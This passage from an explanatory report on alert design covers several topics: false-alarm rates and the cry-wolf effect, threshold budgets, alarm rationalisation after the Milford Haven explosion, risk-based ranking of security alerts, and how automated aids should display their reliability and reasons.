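In the second experiment, 80 new participants could open an image that always showed whether the container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do their arithmetic. Participants checked most alarms at every PPV up to 70%, and none of the 32 participants with PPVs of 10% or 30% ignored as many as nine in ten alarms. Manzey and colleagues had expected participants to check most often at a PPV of 50%, where they were least certain, and to go on ignoring alarms at 10%.

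The least reliable alarms led to the most accurate decisions. Participants handled 98% of alarms correctly when only 10% were genuine, but 87% when 90% were genuine, because many then responded without checking. They accepted a 10% risk of reworking a sound container but not a 10% risk of letting a faulty one through, although both mistakes carried the same penalty. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical-plant story may have made a miss feel worse, or that people may generally prefer to err by following a warning than by ignoring it.

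Checking took time, and participants in the three groups with the lowest PPVs completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. The third experiment, with 60 participants, lengthened each check to about 14 seconds. Participants checked slightly less overall, but the pattern stayed the same. In the fourth, another 60 participants had a third task, exchanging coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. At a PPV of 10%, they ignored most alarms, so the cry-wolf effect returned even though they could check.

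| Experiment | Conditions | Main response at PPV 10% | At 30% and 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No way to check | Ignore | Mixed | Answer | Answer |
| 2 | Check takes 8 seconds | Check | Check | Check | Answer |
| 3 | Check takes 14 seconds | Check | Check | Check | Answer |
| 4 | Check possible, third task added | Ignore | Check | Answer | Answer |

A hospital could keep a fairly low threshold if staff can verify an alert in a few seconds and have the time to do it. Air traffic controllers may be a real example, since they can check a conflict alert at a glance. When staff are busy, the same threshold may cause them to miss more events than it helps them catch. A hospital should decide on its threshold and staffing together, because staff may stop checking alerts in a busy winter if the threshold was set during a quiet trial.

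Manzey and colleagues recommend taking the decision away from operators when nobody can check the alarms. If the PPV is above 50%, people will answer nearly every alarm anyway, so designers may as well automate the response. If it is lower but a miss would be disastrous, operators should be ordered to respond to every alarm. Airlines usually order pilots to do this when a system warns of an imminent collision with another aircraft. Such an order would preserve the higher hit rate of threshold A only if staff had time to answer all 1,040 alerts.

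Real staff probably answer alarms at a different rate from participants in the experiments, but the rate could be higher or lower. They may answer fewer alarms because a real response can take a lot of work, whereas participants only had to click. However, real misses are often far more serious than false alarms, which should make staff answer more. Each block of trials lasted about 13 minutes, which is too short to show habits that might form over years. The check in the experiments also always removed all doubt, whereas looking at a patient's chart often leaves some.

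### Perceived reliability and trust

In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey tested whether participants answered the more reliable alarms because they had come to trust them, and found no evidence of this. Their 56 participants match those of the first of the four experiments in number, sex and mean age, so the two papers probably analyse the same people.

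After the practice session, participants estimated how many alarms had been right. Their estimates were fairly close to the true PPV, though too high at 10% and too low at 70% and 90%. These estimates predicted how often participants later answered alarms (a correlation of 0.65). Participants also rated their trust in the alarms, but there was no statistical evidence that perceived reliability affected responses through trust. Trust was lowest when the PPV was 50% and somewhat higher when it was 10%, perhaps because alarms that are usually wrong are more predictable than alarms that are wrong half the time.

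The study measured trust with a single rating, and its participants had no evidence except the alarm. Wiczorek and Meyer gave 80 students a task in which they could see each product themselves and also had an automated recommendation. Students who trusted the aid more also relied on it more. Trust may matter more when people have to choose between the machine's judgement and their own. But where staff have only the alert, improving its PPV is likely to help more than trying to make them trust it.

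### When a better PPV does not help

In the worked example, threshold B is better because staff answer more alerts when more of them are right. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, describe a case where this did not happen. They showed drivers short clips of real dashcam footage and timed how quickly the drivers spotted a hazard that needed an immediate response.

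In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and 46 drivers had to indicate whether it was on the left or the right. In one block of trials, three beeps announced 80% of the hazards, at times ranging from half a second before the hazard began to a tenth of a second after. Drivers responded faster with beeps at any of these times than in a block without beeps, and the earliest beeps saved them about 0.4 seconds. The warnings helped even when they were badly timed, and even though the system missed one hazard in five.

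In the second experiment, half of the clips contained no hazard, so some beeps were false alarms. The 48 drivers were in two groups, one in which 80% of the beeps were right and one in which 50% were. The beeps in the 50% group gave no information, because half of all clips contained a hazard anyway. The beeps did not make drivers in either group quicker or more accurate at detecting hazards.

If hospital staff behaved like these drivers, they would ignore alerts to the same extent under A and B, and A would catch more events because its hit rate is higher. But the drivers had little need of a warning, since they had nothing to do but watch the road and located about 93% of the hazards correctly. Hazards were also less common than in the first experiment, so the false alarms may not be the only reason the benefit disappeared. The drivers did not ignore the beeps entirely, since on clips without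 a hazard they answered sooner when a false beep had sounded.

Song and Wolfe's explanation is that people may tolerate a certain number of false alarms and then stop paying attention, whatever the PPV. Their drivers experienced at least 20 false alarms in a session, while several simulator studies in which drivers kept using imperfect warnings had eight or fewer. They did not test this explanation directly. They also cite evidence that drivers are more forgiving when they can see a plausible reason for the warning, so the number people tolerate may depend on what causes the false alarms.

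### Whether false alarms harm more than misses

Missing a few events is not always better than raising false alarms. In the driving experiments, warnings helped even when they missed some hazards, but not when they included false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, by Wickens and Colcombe, reports the opposite result. Student pilots used a joystick to hold a cursor on a target, as a stand-in for flying, while monitoring a traffic display for aircraft on a conflicting course. For one group of 12, the alert made as many misses as false alarms. For another 12, it had a lower threshold and made four false alarms for every miss.

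The pilots with the lower threshold were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, and their tracking error was about 11% smaller. Their responses were about a second slower in some conditions, which suggests a mild cry-wolf effect. Wickens and Colcombe reason that pilots who can rely on the system to alert them don't need to keep watching the traffic display, which leaves more attention for flying. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain why conflict detection improved so much, and different pilots tested the two thresholds in separate experiments. The lower threshold produced more false alarms, but its PPV was still 70%, and they warn against assuming that the benefits would extend to systems with a PPV well below 50%.

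Manzey and colleagues also found that a few misses can lead people to do a lot of checking. In their second experiment, participants checked none of the green lights when 98% of them were right, but about 40% when 93% were right. With the third task added, they checked only about 9% when 93% were right.

Misses seem to do the most harm when people rely on the alert so that they can do other work. The pilots had other work to do but the drivers did not, so an alert they could trust to catch everything would not have saved the drivers effort. This may explain why the two studies disagree, although neither compared the two situations directly.

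When events are as rare as in the hospital example, raising the threshold makes the absence of an alert only slightly less reliable. When the system is silent, it is right 99.94% of the time under threshold A and 99.85% under B, while the PPV rises sixfold from A to B. Staff would be unlikely to notice the difference in the silences from experience, so moving from A to B should improve their response to alerts without making them watch much more closely. But B also misses ten more events, and the hospital has to decide whether it can accept that.

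### Working from a budget of false alarms

People often disagree about how many false alarms a miss is worth, and the cost rule is hard to apply until they settle it. They may find it easier to agree on how many false alarms staff can properly deal with in a day. The designer then chooses the threshold with the highest hit rate within that limit, an approach statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson criterion.

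Suppose that the hospital's 10,000 cases arrive over 50 days, or 200 a day, of which on average 199 are harmless. The ward decides that it can investigate two false alarms a day. Dividing the budget by the number of harmless cases gives the highest acceptable false-alarm rate:

F = 2 / 199 = 1%

The hospital then runs the program silently on past cases that experts have judged. It ranks the harmless cases by score and chooses threshold B, at which only the top 1% of them would trigger an alert. Threshold A would produce about 20 false alarms a day, ten times the limit.

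Next, the hospital counts how many of the past events score above the threshold. In the example, 35 of the 50 do, a hit rate of 70%, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. If 70% is too low, the hospital can look for a better detector, add staff or make each alert quicker to check. It can also raise the alert budget, but then it should expect a weaker response from staff. Finally, it should test the threshold on cases that weren't used to set it, since a threshold usually looks better on the data used to choose it.

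Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, followed this procedure for a system that uses microphones on a car's roof to detect vehicles hidden behind a corner. They set each threshold on one part of their recordings and tested it on another. Because the system reassesses the sound about ten times a second, even a small false-alarm rate soon adds up:

| False-alarm rate allowed per time window | False alarms per hour | Hidden vehicles detected |
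|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58 | not stated |
| 2% | 107 | 88% |
| 5% | 262 | 93% |

A budget of 1% here means almost one false alarm a minute, which few drivers would tolerate. The designer should state the budget as a number per hour or per shift, because that is what the user experiences and a percentage can make the budget sound stricter than it is. In the table, raising the budget from 2% to 5% finds five more hidden vehicles in every hundred but adds 155 false alarms an hour.

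These hourly figures are very rough. Xu and Sankar had only about six minutes of recordings without a hazard, so the figure of 107 an hour comes from 11 alarms, and they estimate the true value could be anywhere from 19 to 214. They did not test how drivers would respond to the warnings. Their work is a preprint and is most useful here as an illustration of the method.

Each new site needs its own check that false alarms stay within budget. When Xu and Sankar retrained the system's vehicle-sound recogniser without recordings from the test junction, detection fell to 76% and false alarms rose to 282 an hour. A hospital that copies another's threshold may likewise exceed its budget from the first day, because its patients and records differ.

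A budget limits the number of false alarms but does not guarantee a good PPV. If only 5 of the 10,000 cases involved the event instead of 50, threshold B would still produce two false alarms a day, but its PPV would drop from 26% to about 3%. Staff would see a correct alert about once every two weeks. If people respond mainly to the number of false alarms, as Song and Wolfe suggest, they may still cope. If they respond mainly to the PPV, as in Manzey and colleagues' experiments, many will stop answering unless they can check each alert quickly, and the hospital will need a detector that better separates events from harmless cases, because changing the threshold cannot improve that separation.

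## Cutting, ranking and routing the alerts

A hospital can set each alert's threshold carefully and still overwhelm its staff, because the alerts all compete for their attention. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a count from a large academic health system, where interruptive alerts (pop-ups that a user has to answer or acknowledge) fired 53,106 times a month for inpatients and took up about 71 hours of staff time. That is less than five seconds per alert, so staff can hardly have thought about most of them.

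Alerts accumulate because people add each one for a good reason and nobody is responsible for the total. Lloyd's Register (2024), which inspects and certifies ships, interviewed watchkeepers and analysed shipboard alarm data. It found that many separate alarm requirements had unintended consequences when a single ship had to meet them all. Process plants such as refineries have had this problem for decades, and their engineers have developed a method for reducing the number of existing alarms.

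### The Milford Haven explosion and the standards that followed

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by the UK's Health and Safety Executive, lists several causes. A control valve was shut when the control system showed it as open. The screens gave operators no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep a unit running when they should have shut it down. The operators also received so many alarms during the emergency that they responded less effectively. *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*, by the consultancy Human Reliability, adds that the investigators criticised how the alarms were prioritised. Fewer alarms might have given the operators more time to notice the valve's false reading, but would not have corrected it.

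According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the accident led HSE to look more critically at alarms and to issue guidance. In 1999 EEMUA, an association of equipment users, published the guide EEMUA 191. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that its fourth edition has been released. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 cover many of the same topics. Their central step is *alarm rationalisation*, in which a team reviews each alarm against written principles, decides whether to keep it, and records why.

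### Four questions for each alert

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre's guidance *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) draws on these standards and defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. A message that calls for no action therefore isn't an alarm and belongs in a log or on a display. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out.

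A team can therefore ask four things about each alert: what action it calls for, who should take it, how soon, and what happens if nobody does. The answers usually decide what to do with the alert, as in this invented list from a hospital ward:

| Alert | Action, person and time | If nobody acts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is a high-strength drug" | None | Nothing | Delete |
| Three separate warnings about one failed infusion pump | Nurse replaces the pump, within minutes | Patient misses a dose | Merge into one |
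| Oxygen reading slightly low | Nurse checks the patient, if it lasts | Usually recovers in seconds | Delay by 15 seconds |
| Dose too high for poor kidney function | Pharmacist changes the dose, before dispensing | Possible poisoning | Reroute to the pharmacist |
| Vaccination due | Nurse offers it, before discharge | Small added risk | Put in a ranked list |
| Potentially fatal drug combination | Doctor changes the order, at once | Possible death | Keep as an interruption |

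A delay is safe only if it is short compared with the time available to respond. When merging alerts, the team should keep the one that identifies the cause, because the others mostly describe its effects. A checklist from HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, includes the question of whether the system should have taken the action itself. If staff always answer an alert in the same, correct way, there is little reason to ask them.

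How much an alert annoys staff is a poor guide to whether it should be deleted. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, a hospital asked its physicians about 35 types of alert. The one they considered most problematic warned that pharmacists would no longer check prescriptions after a certain time. That alert matters for safety because a doctor who prescribes after that time may be the last person to check the drug. The hospital removed two other types that it judged not critical to safety, one of which only told physicians that a drug was "powerful".

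Some bad alerts need repair. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* notes that a software release or a new clinical guideline can cause an alert to malfunction. If an alert's override rate jumps in the month of an update, the team should look for a fault before concluding that nobody needs the alert.

### How many alarms one operator can handle

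The IChemE Safety Centre's guidance gives target rates for a large plant with a central control room. Most come from the ISA, IEC and EEMUA documents.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms still active after a long time, such as a day | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

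The first target is based on an estimate that an operator needs ten minutes on average to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. A hospital should set its own target, because its staff also have patients to look after and many of its alerts take less time to resolve. It can use the same reasoning, timing a proper response and working out how many fit into a shift. The IChemE Safety Centre likewise tells other industries to adapt the figures to their own situation. Its targets reflect professional consensus, and its guidance includes no accident data showing that plants that meet them are safer.

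An average alarm rate can hide the periods when alarms matter most. If an operator receives 72 alarms in a 12-hour shift, the average is one every ten minutes, which meets the target even if 60 of them arrive within the same ten minutes, when something has gone badly wrong. Human Reliability warns that companies often concentrate on the average rate and neglect such floods, as well as the long-standing alarms that clutter the screen and mask new ones. Operators have little need of alarms while a plant is stable, so reducing alarms only during quiet shifts doesn't solve the main problem.

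Reviewing every alarm takes a lot of work, and the IChemE Safety Centre accepts that an existing plant may start with its "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. If the ten most frequent alarms produce more than 5% of the total, the centre rates the system as poor and recommends dealing with those ten. But the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) says that meeting EEMUA 191 can mean reducing alarms by an order of magnitude, which organisations struggle to do while keeping operators aware of what the plant is doing.

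### Grading, rerouting and blocking

Grading alerts by severity lets staff answer the worst first, provided the top grade stays rare. The industry target is about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. The IChemE Safety Centre advises a full review for plants far from this target, because changing priorities one alarm at a time can make matters worse. At the specialist hospital that graded its prescription alerts, the lowest-grade alerts almost never stopped a prescription, yet they kept appearing. A team that moves an alert to the lowest grade should reconsider whether anyone needs it.

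Rerouting makes sense when another person has the knowledge and authority to act, as a pharmacist often does with a drug dose. But an alert that is wrong nine times in ten will be wrong just as often when it goes to a pharmacist instead of a doctor. If a hospital sends its pharmacists 1,000 alerts a month and each takes three minutes, they will spend 50 hours a month on them. *CancelRx implementation* examines a system that electronically tells a pharmacy that a patient should stop a medication. Three months after the system was introduced, pharmacists were already frustrated by the number of messages they considered low-value. The study suggests that this may lead them to click through all the messages, including those that need action. One remedy it proposes is to pass the messages to other staff such as technicians, which will help only if technicians have the time.

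Alerts that appear on the screen without interrupting staff are less distracting, but staff also give them less attention. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that health care providers responded far more to interruptive alerts than to non-interruptive ones, and it argues against switching the interruptive ones off. Postponing an alert saved providers no time compared with completing it, partly because postponed alerts fired again. The study therefore suggests a longer interval before an alert returns, or a limit of two or three firings per visit. A non-interruptive alert is reasonable for a vaccination that can wait until the afternoon, but not for a potentially fatal drug combination.

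A *hard stop* blocks an action until the user does something more demanding than clicking "OK". *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes one that Procop and colleagues studied. Physicians had to telephone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They called about only 3% of the alerts, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years. That sum leaves out the physicians' time. The 3% is also hard to interpret, because busy physicians may have given up on repeat tests they needed.

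Blocking a needed drug can do more harm than blocking a blood test. The same paper cites a multicentre randomised trial from 2006 as evidence that interruptive alerts can delay treatment. A hospital should therefore reserve hard stops for actions that are almost never right, and give staff a quick way to override them. It should also measure how long patients wait when a block is mistaken, since a low override rate would make a harmful hard stop look like a success. The paper's own remedy for duplicate orders was a visual aid in the ordering system, which it describes as more sustainable than making the wrong action harder to take.

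### Grouping security alerts by risk

In a security operations centre, analysts review alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement by Yang and colleagues in one large organisation, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At that rate, an analyst who checked 100 alerts a day would come across one linked to an attack every 100 working days on average. The figure comes from a single environment, and some of the other alerts may have been right about lesser problems.

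Analysts cope by skimming for high-severity alerts or by writing rules that suppress whole classes of alert. Ndichu and colleagues warn that this creates blind spots that skilled attackers can exploit. Unlike a hospital's patients, attackers can adapt to suppression rules. An attacker who learns which alerts analysts no longer read can choose a method that triggers only those.

*Risk-based alerting* keeps the individual alerts and looks for combinations of them. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but if all three occur on one computer within a day, an attacker may have infected it and started copying its data. The system adds up such signs for each computer or user and sends the case for human review when the total passes a threshold. Organisations that adopted the method have reported large improvements, including an 80% cut in alerts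 at one of them, but the evidence is anecdotal.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested the idea on eight sets of alerts in which every alert carried a label, true or false. They gave each alert a risk score and ranked the alerts by it instead of applying a threshold. The score combined five signs of an attack:

- many alerts on the same computer in a short time
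- many different kinds of alert on the same computer
- a kind of alert that rarely occurs
- alerts that do not recur at regular intervals, as those from scheduled tasks do
- a high severity level

Uetz and colleagues measured each ranking by its AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A random order scores 0.5 and a perfect order scores 1. The combined score averaged 0.92 across the eight sets, while severity alone averaged 0.72. The variety of alerts was the best single sign, at 0.87. For each set, they weighted the five signs using only the other seven sets, so they did not tune the score to the alerts it ranked.

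The gain is easier to see for an analyst who has time for only a tenth of the alerts. These are the results for the two sets with the smallest share of true alerts:

| Alerts in the set | True alerts | True alerts in the top tenth, by combined score | By severity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,186 | 44 | 43 | 28.6 on average |
| 1,819 | 51 | 50 | 7.7 on average |

In the first set, an analyst who read only the top tenth would read about 919 alerts instead of 9,186 and miss one true alert. About 95% of those 919 alerts would still be false. If the ranking worked equally well where only 0.01% of alerts were true, about one alert in a thousand in the top tenth would be true, so analysts would have far fewer alerts to read but would still spend nearly all their time on false ones.

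The author of a detection rule assigns its severity level in advance. The result for severity is weak because the level describes only how bad the attack would be if the alert were right, not how likely a particular alert is to be right. By the cost rule for thresholds, a sensible order of work depends on both.

The ranking also loses much of its advantage when analysts need it immediately. The best version uses alerts from before and after the one it is scoring, so an analyst has to wait for the score, for example half an hour. When Uetz and colleagues restricted it to earlier alerts, the average AUROC fell to 0.75, barely above that of severity alone. They call this drop manageable, but in one set the AUROC fell from almost perfect to 0.60. The better version could work for a centre that reviews alerts in hourly batches, but not for one that has to stop ransomware within minutes.

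Seven of the eight sets came from test networks with simulated users. The eighth came from a real company's servers, but the researchers had simulated the attack. The ranking was almost perfect on that set. An attacker who knows the method could space out the steps so that few alerts fall close together, although Uetz and colleagues point out that one step often triggers several rules at once. They did not test the ranking with analysts, who may distrust it and keep checking the bottom of the list. To help with this, they suggest showing which signs contributed most to each score and letting analysts switch between the ranked list and the usual time order.

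### Replacing alarms with a ranked list

*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how reviewers at Delphi, a group at Carnegie Mellon University, abandoned statistical alerts. Delphi checks up to five million data points a day for disease outbreaks and faulty data, and its earlier alerts numbered tens of thousands a day. The reviewers inspected the data by hand instead, guided by hunches and the news, and missed events in smaller regions. When the alerts they did read were uninteresting, they couldn't tell whether the day was calm or someone had set the thresholds badly.

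The new system scores each data point by how far it is from the expected value and lists the largest differences first. Reviewers work down the list and stop when the entries no longer seem worth their time. They can also filter the list and compare a county with its neighbours or its state.

Over three months, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as with the manual inspection they had fallen back on, although Joshi and colleagues present this as a gain over alert-based methods. Reviewers were also five or six times as fast (the paper gives both figures) as with an earlier, bare version of the ranked list, so the filters and context helped a good deal. There were only three reviewers, and the system's builders ran the evaluation. Joshi and colleagues report that reviewers never had to correct a recorded event, but not how many events they missed.

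An older medical study gives some independent support for ranking. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012) used the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients to look for treatment decisions that were unusual for patients in a similar condition. A panel of 15 experts reviewed a sample of the resulting alerts and judged between 25% and 66% of them useful, depending on the kind of decision and how unusual it was. Alerts for the strongest outliers were most often useful. A simple alarm looks the same whether a case is just over the threshold or far beyond it, so it doesn't show which alerts are more likely to be useful.

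A ranked list suits work that can wait until someone reads it. It cannot replace the alarm for a patient who has stopped breathing, because it does not alert anyone. The reader also decides where to stop, which may be after 50 entries on Monday and after ten on a busy Friday. Managers should set a minimum number of entries to read and record where each reader stopped, because everything below that point has in effect been suppressed.

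### Checking the alerts that nobody sees

Any of these changes can hide an important alert. Before making a cut, a team can follow the IChemE Safety Centre's advice and replay the past month or year as if the change were already in place, to see how many alerts would disappear. The team should then check past incidents and near misses to see whether the cut would have hidden an alert that helped someone intervene.

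After the cut, the system should keep generating the suppressed alerts silently so that experts can judge a random sample of them. If a share *q* of the suppressed alerts matter, the probability that a sample of *n* contains none of these is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still plausible after a clean sample, which is roughly

q = 3 / n

Suppose a hospital suppresses 20,000 alerts a month, and experts find nothing important in a sample of 300. The true share of important alerts could still be as high as 1%, or 200 a month. To bring that limit down to 20 a month, the experts would have to judge about 3,000 alerts and again find nothing important.

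Random sampling can therefore reveal a bad cut but will seldom find a rare, disastrous miss. In the larger set of security alerts above, the one true alert that missed the top tenth was among about 8,270 others, and a random sample of 300 would have had less than a 4% chance of including it. Experts should sample more heavily from alerts just below the cut-off and from types where a miss could kill someone, then weight the results when they estimate the total. Whenever a patient suffers an avoidable injury or an intruder gets in, someone should also search the suppressed alerts for a warning.

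Operators in process plants can also *shelve* a nuisance alarm, which silences it for a limited time before the system restores it. A hospital or security team can similarly give every suppression rule an expiry date and a named owner, so that a rule written for a faulty sensor does not stay in place and hide a real failure later.

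## Choosing what the system shows about its reliability and reasons

The alerts that remain after a review have to give people enough information to act on. If a pop-up shows only "high risk", a nurse can judge it only by her memory of earlier ones. The usual remedy is *transparency*, meaning what a system shows users about its state, reasons, reliability and limits. In experiments, some additions to a display helped people, some made no difference, and some gave people more work and a poorer grasp of the situation.

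A display can disclose four things:

- what the system is doing and whether it is working
- how likely this output is to be right
- the evidence behind the output
- the cases that the system does not cover

A display can cover some information about a system's reliability and reasons well and leave out the rest. A satnav may show that it has a strong signal and that it chose a route to avoid a traffic jam, but not that its map is three years old. The driver could then be directed to a bridge that has since been demolished.

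### Three levels of transparency

Many experiments on transparency use a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues developed for the US Army in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The model has three levels of information, one for each part of situation awareness, which *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes in detail. The examples here are invented and involve a robot that carries supplies for soldiers.

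| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's current state, goals and plans | "Heading for the meeting point" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "Taking the longer road to avoid mud" |
| 3 | Its predictions, their chance of success and their uncertainty | "Arriving in 10 to 15 minutes with half the battery left" |

The model has no separate level for the cases that a system does not cover, so a designer who follows it should add them.

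Most experiments use level 1 as the baseline and add the other levels to it, so they show little about what level 1 achieves alone. The closest evidence comes from three experiments on plant operations in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. In the first two, operators performed better when displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components. The benefit did not appear in the third, where the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays.

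For level 2, the 2018 paper describes two experiments with RoboLeader, a program that suggests route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles. In the first, participants knew little about the alternative route. When RoboLeader gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, they accepted fewer suggestions uncritically and chose better routes, without reporting a higher workload. When it also gave the age of the report ("1 hour"), the benefit disappeared. Participants may not have known how to interpret the age, because fog reported an hour ago could still be there or could have cleared. In the second experiment, participants already had information about both routes. The reasons then helped little, and they seemed to harm the performance of people who described themselves as prone to complacency.

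The evidence for level 3 is more favourable. Participants who saw a supply robot's predictions understood its reasoning better and could better foresee what it would do. Adding information about its uncertainty didn't improve their understanding further. But in two experiments with a program that proposed plans for unmanned vehicles, participants performed best with the fullest display, which included uncertainty. These participants had to accept or reject each plan, so they could use the uncertainty in a decision, while those with the robot only had to monitor what the robot was doing.

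None of these displays raised the workload that participants reported, although they took longer to respond in one of the planning experiments. The US Army study *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) found a different result with 24 aviators, who handled several tasks at once while a program took over some of the work at busy times. When the display showed the program's state and reasons, the aviators' workload rose and they understood the situation less well. Vogl and colleagues recommend a plain display by default, with more detail on demand or in selected phases of flight. The sample was small, but each aviator tried every version of the display, and someone handling several urgent tasks plausibly has little attention left for an explanation.

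Overall estimates of transparency's effect also differ. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed. Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies could not establish that transparency improves performance on average. Researchers use "transparency" for anything from a status light to a bar chart of an algorithm's calculations, so a designer cannot tell from either average whether a particular addition is worth making.

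### Which reliability figure to show

A vendor can accurately describe one detector with several different percentages. Du and colleagues tested which of these percentages people can use. They analysed data from 60 students who controlled a simulated swarm of drones. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while looking for a person in four photographs from the drones. They could see only one task at a time, and each switch took half a second. A detector announced "Danger" when it recognised a threat and otherwise stayed silent.

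Each student completed 50 ten-second trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one. A threat was present in 30% of the trials. Du and colleagues told one group what share of all the detector's outputs were right. They told a second group the *predictive values*, which are the share of alarms that were right and the share of silences that were right. A third group learned the hit rate and the *correct-rejection rate*, the share of harmless cases on which the detector stays silent. Every student first had to calculate their group's figures from an example, and the figures then stayed on the screen.

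| Figures the group saw | Less reliable detector | More reliable detector | Silences accepted without checking | Average total score, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all outputs that are right | 74% | 90% | 47% and 80% | 10.6 and 12.2 |
| Share of alarms, and of silences, that are right | 54%, 92% | 78%, 97% | 84% and 91% | 11.0 and 12.2 |
| Hit rate and correct-rejection rate | 87%, 69% | 93%, 89% | 38% and 60% | 9.9 and 11.4 |

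In the last two columns, results for the less reliable detector come first. Students who saw the hit and correct-rejection rates scored worst with both detectors, because they spent too much time checking photographs when the detector was silent. The three groups detected threats about equally well, and the whole difference in scores came from the joystick task. The groups also did not differ reliably in how much they trusted the detector or how often they acted on its alarms without checking.

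Du and colleagues explain the result by how directly a person can use each figure. A student facing a silent detector wants to know how likely it is that there is no threat. For the less reliable detector, the answer is 92%, and the second group could read it off the screen. The third group saw a correct-rejection rate of 69%, which sounds like a poor reason to rely on silence. To get from one to the other, they would have had to combine it with the hit rate and the base rate:

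(0.69 × 0.70) / (0.69 × 0.70 + 0.13 × 0.30) = 92%

Nobody had told them the base rate of 30%, and few people could do this sum in ten seconds while steering.

Du and colleagues treat the predictive value as the ideal level of reliance, so if 92% of silences are right, a person should accept 92% of them. But as with the airport alarms, a person who checked the other 8% at random would find few of the threats, so the scores are better evidence than the level of reliance that the predictive values helped.

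The overall figure worked almost as well in this experiment, but it would be a bad choice where events are rare. The airport aid is right 95% of the time overall, but only 16% of its alarms are right. A broken aid that never raised an alarm would have a higher overall figure, 99%.

Du and colleagues suggest that people might use the hit rate properly if they also knew the base rate. Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) give a reason to doubt this in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*. They told 28 radiologists how common breast cancer was in a group of patients, the hit and false-alarm rates of an imaginary detection program, and whether the program had flagged a particular mammogram. The radiologists then estimated the chance that the patient had cancer. They saw the rates both as fractions and as counts such as 5 in 1,000, and had no time limit.

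On average, the radiologists' estimates were 30 percentage points too high, and the base rate did not significantly affect them. In some trials, a program with a 100% hit rate had not flagged the mammogram, so the chance of cancer was zero, yet the radiologists still overestimated it. The task was artificial, because they never saw a mammogram and some of the imaginary programs had unrealistically high false-alarm rates. Still, if radiologists cannot do this calculation reliably in a quiet room, designers should not leave it to a nurse on a busy ward, but should calculate the PPV for the place where people will use the system and display it.

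### Graded alarms and stated confidence

A PPV describes a whole class of alerts, some of which are much more likely to be right than others. A *likelihood alarm* separates them into two or more grades, such as "caution" for a possible threat and "warning" for a probable one. Du and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that people generally trust and follow the higher grades more, as they should. But following the grades does not always improve decisions. In a study by Fletcher and colleagues, participants looked for targets in simulated sonar returns. Rings showing how likely each return was to be a target did not help them tell targets from noise.

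*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) also found that confidence labels did not help. On each of 200 missions, 131 students chose which of two unmanned vehicles to send, considering each vehicle's speed, fuel use and visibility to others, as well as conditions such as rain. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. For about half of the students, it also labelled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", which they knew meant 90% and 60% accuracy.

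The students accepted more recommendations with the higher label, including more wrong ones, and rejected more with the lower label, including more right ones. The gains and losses cancelled out, so students who saw the labels did no better overall than those who did not.

The rule for setting thresholds helps explain this. Both kinds of mistake were equally bad here, so a student with no other information should have accepted any recommendation that was more likely right than wrong. Recommendations with either label met that standard, so the label should not have changed the decision. In an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots flying in icy conditions saw how confident a decision aid was in its advice, and they followed less of its wrong advice as a result. That aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% when it was low, so rejecting all low-confidence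 advice was a good strategy. Some of the pilots did this, although it made them reject some correct advice too.

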